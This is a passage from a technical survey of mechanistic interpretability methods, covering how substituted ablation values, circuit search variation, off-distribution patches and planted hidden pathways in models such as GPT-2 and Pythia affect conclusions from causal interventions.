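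The substituted value can also change where a model appears to recall facts. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's token embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. They restored the attention outputs of five adjacent layers at the last token and measured how much of the lost probability came back. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

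The map with the fitted constant is sharper, but its high peak partly results from the method. The fitting minimises the gap that remains after restoration, so it selects constants that give the restored layers high recovery. The low values for the middle layers are more informative because they are low despite this bias towards high recovery.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two searches can return different circuits for reasons unrelated to the substituted value. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to supply the target. The contrast prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, which removes the clue and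 changes nothing else.

They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they drew three new sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each with values from the contrast prompts, producing 75 circuits in all.

The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger, but these differences don't show that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, the connections that seemed specific to one band helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches within a single band also found different circuits that did the same job.

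The tests can detect real differences. Small transformers were trained to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised list, and ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. The same procedure then found differences both in the circuits and in what the circuits did.

Given these results, if a search with means and a search with contrast values return different connections, they may differ no more than two searches with the same value would. Repeating the search with each value would show how much variation to expect. Running each circuit with the other value would show whether the differences affect performance.

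The number of connections is also unreliable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two to three, but transfer between bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared scoring a circuit with only the connections that ACDC selected and scoring it with every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 points higher when they kept every outgoing connection. For the IOI circuit, however, Miller and colleagues obtained higher scores when they ablated individual connections. Neither method always gives higher scores, so scores are hard to compare unless researchers report which method they used.

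### What holds up under another value

Comparisons made with a single value seem to change less than absolute scores do when that value is replaced with another. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interactions between the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. They used two values, the mean over prompts whose start year ends in 01 and the value from the matching 01 prompt.

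With means, ablating the second MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The layers partly compensate for each other, so the single effects understate their joint importance by 0.216. With matched prompts, this interaction was 0.194. For each of the six pairs of layers, the interaction had the same sign under both values and differed by at most 0.05, so both values support the same conclusion about which layers compensate for each other. But this is a mild test because the two values come from the same set of prompts, and zero ablation might give a different result.

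Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a larger change in the substituted values, from zeros to means. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. They asked whether the same components recur in a task's circuit from prompt to prompt (consistency) and whether ablating the circuit harms its own task more than others (specificity).

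Two methods found the circuits by using gradients to estimate how much substituting each component's contrast value would change the output. These methods are much faster than patching every component separately. Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 prompts. The contrast prompts for IOI and the multiple-choice tasks came from the MIB benchmark. The IOI contrast prompts still repeat a name, so the IOI circuits may leave out components that respond equally to either repeated name, as happened to the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

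Li and Subramani then set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They used two scores:

- Necessity compares the circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mixture of heads and MLPs. It is the accuracy with the random set ablated, minus the accuracy with the circuit ablated, divided by the intact accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average fall when the circuits of the other tasks are ablated.

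They repeated the tests with the mean over the contrast prompts of the task being measured. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the averages were:

| Search method | Score | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| EAP-IG | specificity gap | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| RelP | necessity | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| RelP | specificity gap | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |

The main conclusion is the same under zero and mean ablation. Ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own, because the circuits for different tasks share many components. Across all pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for both search methods.

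Circuits of individual MLP neurons showed the reverse pattern. When zeros were substituted, their specificity gaps were 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. The drops in accuracy under the two substituted values were less correlated (0.86 and 0.80), although the specificity gaps were still correlated at 0.93 and 0.85.

Zero and mean ablation probably agree here, despite the large differences between them for single heads, partly because the circuits contain many MLP blocks. In one model, MLP blocks made up about 4% of all components but up to 41% of a circuit, and replacing many of them with constants may cause severe damage whether the constants are zeros or means. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it can't fall any further once the model gets every answer wrong. Finally, the specificity gap subtracts the result of one ablation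 from that of another made with the same value, so any harm that zeros do equally to all circuits cancels out.

The search method affected these results more than the substituted value did. EAP-IG and RelP found circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Necessity differed about fivefold between the methods, but by only 0.03 between substituting zeros and substituting means.

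Li and Subramani changed only the value used to test the circuits. Both search methods used contrast values, so the high correlations don't show that a search with zeros or means would have found the same components. In the compiled model that counts the letter "x", searching with zeros instead of values from another prompt added a connection to the circuit.

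## Tests where the true mechanism is known

An off-distribution value can still lead to a correct conclusion if later layers respond to it as they would to an ordinary value. But they may instead reach the same answer by a route that ordinary inputs never use. The output can be identical in both cases, so experimenters usually can't tell them apart in a trained network. Researchers have therefore turned to networks whose mechanism they know because they built all or part of it. Some tests use models compiled with Tracr, but most of these models lack the interactions that make trained networks hard to interpret. Other tests use tiny hand-made networks, or trained language models with added pathways.

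### Mixing two natural states

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) first asked how often interventions leave the region of natural states, meaning the states that a network produces on ordinary inputs. They proved that mixing coordinates from two natural states can almost always produce a state outside this region.

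Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc.

They prove in general that mixing can leave a region unless the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state with the right first coordinate and patching in each remaining coordinate from a natural state that has the right value. If every patch stays inside the region, the final combination must belong to it. A convex region that contains every combination is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and any correlation between coordinates that cuts off a corner lets mixing leave the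 region.

A head's output is one block of coordinates in the network's full state, so the same reasoning applies to patching a head with its value from another prompt. The theorem doesn't establish how often a particular experiment produces an impossible mixture, or whether the mixture matters.

Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence in language models for three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two classes to a state.
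- A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a state with a few active features, replaces the state with its own approximate reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in a state to exchange between two prompts.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

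### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence has no effect on later computation. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ changes nothing after that layer. More generally, Grant and colleagues call a change behaviourally null if the rest of the network gives the same output with and without it. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, raising it from 0.5 to 3 may create an unnatural state but can't change the output. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Adding $v$ leaves the sum $Wh$ unchanged but can alter its individual terms, which would matter for a claim about those terms.

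Divergence becomes harmful to a claim about the network's usual mechanism when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$s = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) + \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network chooses class A if $s$ is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Adding the mean difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the B states turns both into A:

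| State | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The third unit is zero on all natural states, yet it alone produces the first patched answer. The second patched answer comes from the first unit, which also identifies a natural A state. The same intervention can therefore succeed through an ordinary mechanism on one prompt and a hidden pathway on another, and a 100% success rate would not distinguish the two cases.

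Moving a patched state closer to natural ones doesn't always solve the problem. The average of the two A states, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, sets all three units to zero, so the network assigns it to class B. This value activates no hidden pathway, but an experimenter using it to represent class A would wrongly conclude that the state has no influence on the decision.

A hidden pathway can also leave the answer unchanged in the contexts tested but change it in others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context input and a third class, C. Without a patch, the network never chooses C while the context input is below 1. After the first patch, it chooses C once the input exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

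### Training patches to stay near natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of DAS, which Geiger and colleagues developed as an extension of interchange interventions. In the simplest version, DAS learns a single direction $v$ of length 1. If $h_t$ is the state on the prompt under study and $h_s$ the state on the source prompt, the patched state is

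$$\hat h = h_t + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_t)\,v.$$

This replaces the component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Training adjusts $v$ until patching produces the answer a hypothesis predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often it does so on new pairs. The substituted value therefore comes partly from a real run and partly from optimisation.

The extra term is the Counterfactual Latent loss,

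$$\tfrac12 \|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{CL}}$ is an average of natural states in which the hypothesis's variables have the values the patch is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a small synthetic network, a version applied only to the learned directions reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. This version also helped directions trained on some classes work on others. Across 30 synthetic training runs, greater divergence was associated with lower accuracy on new classes ($R^2 = 0.73$).

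Grant and colleagues describe this as a first step, because the loss reduces all divergence rather than targeting the harmful kind. A small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway. The loss also requires labelled states that match the hypothesis, and its target is an average. In the example above, if the hypothesis included only the two classes, the loss would move patched states towards $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which the network doesn't classify as class A.

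### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown how a direction found by DAS could use a hidden pathway. In their toy network, an input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second would affect the output but is always 0.

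Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Replacing the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This second patch leaves the third unit unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and adds part of it to the second.

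MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, but its output has only 768 dimensions. Changes within a subspace covering at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on IOI with pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. They trained DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the known circuit. They then split the learned direction into the part that the MLP's output matrix reads and the part that it ignores, and repeated the main comparison in the residual stream:

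| What they patched at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| all hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| only the part that it ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

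Patching all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the right answer, while patching one direction within them removed nearly half of the model's preference for it. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores was removed, even though patching this part alone did nothing. The comparison with the full patch already casts doubt on the claim that this MLP normally carries the order of the names. In the residual stream, the learned direction also had a larger effect than the full patch, but both patches indicated the same location.

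Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct answer, also fails the test of splitting a direction. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the part of the third unit's direction that affects it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

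That result depends on using a vector shorter than length 1. The formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling gives a patched state of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5. The test then doesn't reject the third unit. But it doesn't reject $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ either, because every direction that affects a single output has the same readable part after rescaling. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

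More generally, Wu and colleagues argue that a faithful description of natural states may include directions that only partly affect the output. The toy network's natural states all lie along $(1, 0, 1)$, which has a component that doesn't affect the output. Both patched states, $(1, 0, 5)$ and $(3, 2, 1)$, lie off this line, so being off-distribution doesn't distinguish the patch that seems right from the one that seems wrong. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the coordinates exchanges the roles of the two directions. They think it is meaningful in a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

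The two groups also disagree about the evidence from language models. Wu and colleagues think the first experiment found nothing, because only 4.2% of answers changed. They object that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so three components that each removed half of the preference would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, arguing that training a direction on a single pair of facts only trains it to return the source's answer.

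When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. So both groups agree about where the information mainly lies, but they disagree about what to call a pathway that only a patch activates. Wu and colleagues would consider it interesting evidence of latent causal structure, which is reasonable for a claim about what the network can compute. Makelov and colleagues' warning still applies to claims about what the network does on ordinary text, whatever the pathway is called.

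### Pathways planted in language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made hidden pathways testable by adding them to four trained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" after a gendered noun.

A planted unit reads the input $x$ of a later MLP at the last token and computes

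$$\max(0,\; u^\top x - b).$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value that $u^\top x$ reaches on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and can fire only if an intervention pushes the network further in direction $u$. Each modified model contained 24 such units. Half responded to directions in which natural states vary a lot, and the other half to directions in which they hardly vary. The units influenced the output in one of four ways:

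| Kind of pathway | What the units do when they fire |
|---|---|
| silent | write directly towards an answer or a random token |
| hijack | drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer |
| distributed | drive 64 existing neurons |
| in-range | drive 128 existing neurons, keeping each within its usual range |

In the first three kinds, at least one neuron or planted unit behaves in a way it never does naturally, while in the last, only the combination of values is unnatural.

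The interventions replaced the residual stream at one token. Some used the full state from the paired prompt. Others used mean differences multiplied by up to 5, or DAS directions multiplied by up to 4, sometimes mixed with a random direction. Liu and Chen also trained DAS with the planted pathways present. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including controls without pathways.

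Each intervention was labeled by running it again with the planted pathways switched off. If it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it was counted as a wrong-mechanism success. These labels are exact for the planted pathways, but they wouldn't reveal a hidden pathway the model already had.

### Can distance identify a wrong mechanism?

Liu and Chen tested whether a patch's distance from natural states can identify harmful patches, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

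On the gender task, two measures of distance from nearby natural states had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, below chance for every model and every kind of pathway. An AUROC of 0.21 means that the genuine success was further from natural states in about 79% of pairs. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway favouring the intended answer lets a small, ordinary-looking change produce that answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

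Reversing the detector wouldn't solve the problem, because the same measures had AUROCs from 0.20 to 0.62 on the agreement task. Distance did better when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions and asked whether planted pathways supplied most of the decision margin. One of the two measures then had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84. Distance thus helps to find patches that disturb the network, but not to tell which successful patches are misleading.

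These results matter for *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The library flags a patch as harmful if it has a large effect and a large Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. Among successful interventions, Liu and Chen found AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82 for this distance. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation, which seems right. Grant and colleagues had proposed a different check, which adds the unnatural part of a patched state to other natural states and tests whether the output changes. Its AUROCs were just as inconsistent, from 0.23 to 0.87.

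### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen propose a test that examines what a patch does to later layers:

1. On natural prompts, record the usual range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin, meaning its logit minus that of the other answer.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron to stay within its usual range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
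4. Divide the loss of margin by the median margin on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

The Hidden-Pathway Contribution is the drop in the intervention's margin under clamping, divided by the natural margin. For example, if the natural margin is 2 and an intervention gives a margin of 4 that falls to 1 under clamping, the score is $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$. The test doesn't require knowing where a hidden pathway might be, and changes that later layers don't use don't affect the score.

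A variant first moves each layer's activations towards combinations seen on similar natural prompts, then clamps them. The table gives the range of average AUROCs over the four models, again for successful interventions only:

| Task | Kind of pathway | Distance from nearby natural states | Clamping | Correcting combinations, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender | silent, hijack, distributed | 0.21–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
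| gender | in-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| agreement | silent, hijack, distributed | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| agreement | in-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

Clamping works well when the pathway drives individual neurons out of their usual range, but these cases are easy by design. A silent planted unit is always zero in normal use, so clamping it to its usual range switches it off. Liu and Chen obtained the labels in almost the same way, so they treat these results as a sanity check.

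The in-range pathways are a harder test because no single neuron has an unusual value. On the three larger models, simple clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Correcting combinations raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85, except for the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score was 0.48. That figure comes from only 6 of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score.

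Results from individual configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one configuration on a different GPU, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and one AUROC changed by 0.21. The averages over many configurations are more reliable.

### Scaled and optimised values

Optimisation often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with one of the first three kinds of pathway present, the planted pathway supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share for silent pathways ranged from 1% in GPT-2 to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS seems to select whatever changes the answer most easily, so its accuracy alone can't show which mechanism it used.

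Optimising a direction on the unmodified model didn't fully prevent patches from succeeding through the silent pathways. Liu and Chen trained such directions, then scaled them and applied them in the models with silent pathways. On the gender task, the pathways supplied most of the margin in 53% to 63% of successes. The pathways weren't present during training, so the directions couldn't have been optimised to use them. The directions probably activated the pathways by overshooting the natural change, since the planted units fire only above their thresholds.

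A further test on GPT-2 penalised DAS for creating unnatural activations in later MLPs. On the gender task with the first three kinds of pathway, the penalty reduced the share of successes that came mainly from the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked less well for restricted DAS, which is barred from using the 32 directions in which natural states vary most and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways, because a penalty can redirect the search to the natural mechanism only if the search is free to use that mechanism.

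Liu and Chen don't report full patches separately for the models with planted pathways. They do so for the unmodified models, where they count a Hidden-Pathway Contribution above 1 as a warning sign:

| Substituted value in unmodified models | Highest share of successes with the warning sign |
|---|---|
| full state from the paired prompt | 0.0% |
| scaled mean difference | 0.2% |
| DAS direction | 0.8% |
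| DAS direction mixed with a random one | 0.0% |

These are the highest averages for any model and task, including IOI. Full patches from a real run did best, but only by a tiny margin, and all four rates are low. The extra risk from scaling and optimisation was much clearer with planted pathways, which Liu and Chen had made easy to use.

Restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. On the agreement task, 49 of its 154 successes showed the warning sign with one main direction of variation excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. All of these came from patches at the last token, where full patches and scaled mean differences never showed the warning sign. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS with one direction excluded succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks and never showed it. So success after such a restriction is not in itself evidence of a hidden pathway, because the natural signal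 may extend beyond the excluded directions.

The warning sign can also be wrong in either direction. In the earlier example, the score of 1.5 would trigger it, although the answer survives clamping with a margin of 1. If a margin of 0.5 became −0.5, the answer would change, but the score would be only 0.5. To see how much the check misses, Liu and Chen applied it to known wrong-mechanism successes in the modified models. It caught 80% to 94% of those from the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models are good evidence against pathways that drive single neurons out of range, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations. The Qwen cases remain candidates, partly because self-repair after clamping can distort the estimate.

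### From planted pathways to ordinary heads

Planted pathways show that a patch can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and which checks would detect this. They can't show how often it happens in ordinary networks, because Liu and Chen chose how strong the pathways were. For the first three kinds of pathway, exceeding a unit's threshold by one natural standard deviation moves the logit difference by about 3, so an optimiser is likely to use them. Fewer searches would probably use weaker pathways.

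The experiments also replaced the whole residual stream at a token, not the output of one head. A full patch takes everything at that position from one real run, whereas patching a single head mixes two runs there, so the 0.0% rate for full patches doesn't carry over to counterfactual ablation of a head. But patching one head usually changes the stream less than a full patch, so it may be less likely to push a later unit past its threshold.

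The clamping test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss any effect of patching a head that passes through later attention heads. Liu and Chen also didn't test zero ablation, mean ablation, optimal constants or hand-set attention patterns. Of the values they did test, scaled mean differences are the closest to a hypothesis-based value because the experimenter chooses both a direction and a size, but they still come from averages of real states.

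A test on heads would need a graded measure of the effect. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on the heads of layer 8 one at a time, the interchange intervention accuracy was 0% for every head, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. But when they patched all the heads except one, accuracy fell most if the omitted head was 8.6 or 8.10. With a graded measure, an experimenter could plant a pathway after a well-understood head and compare how often each standard value activates it.
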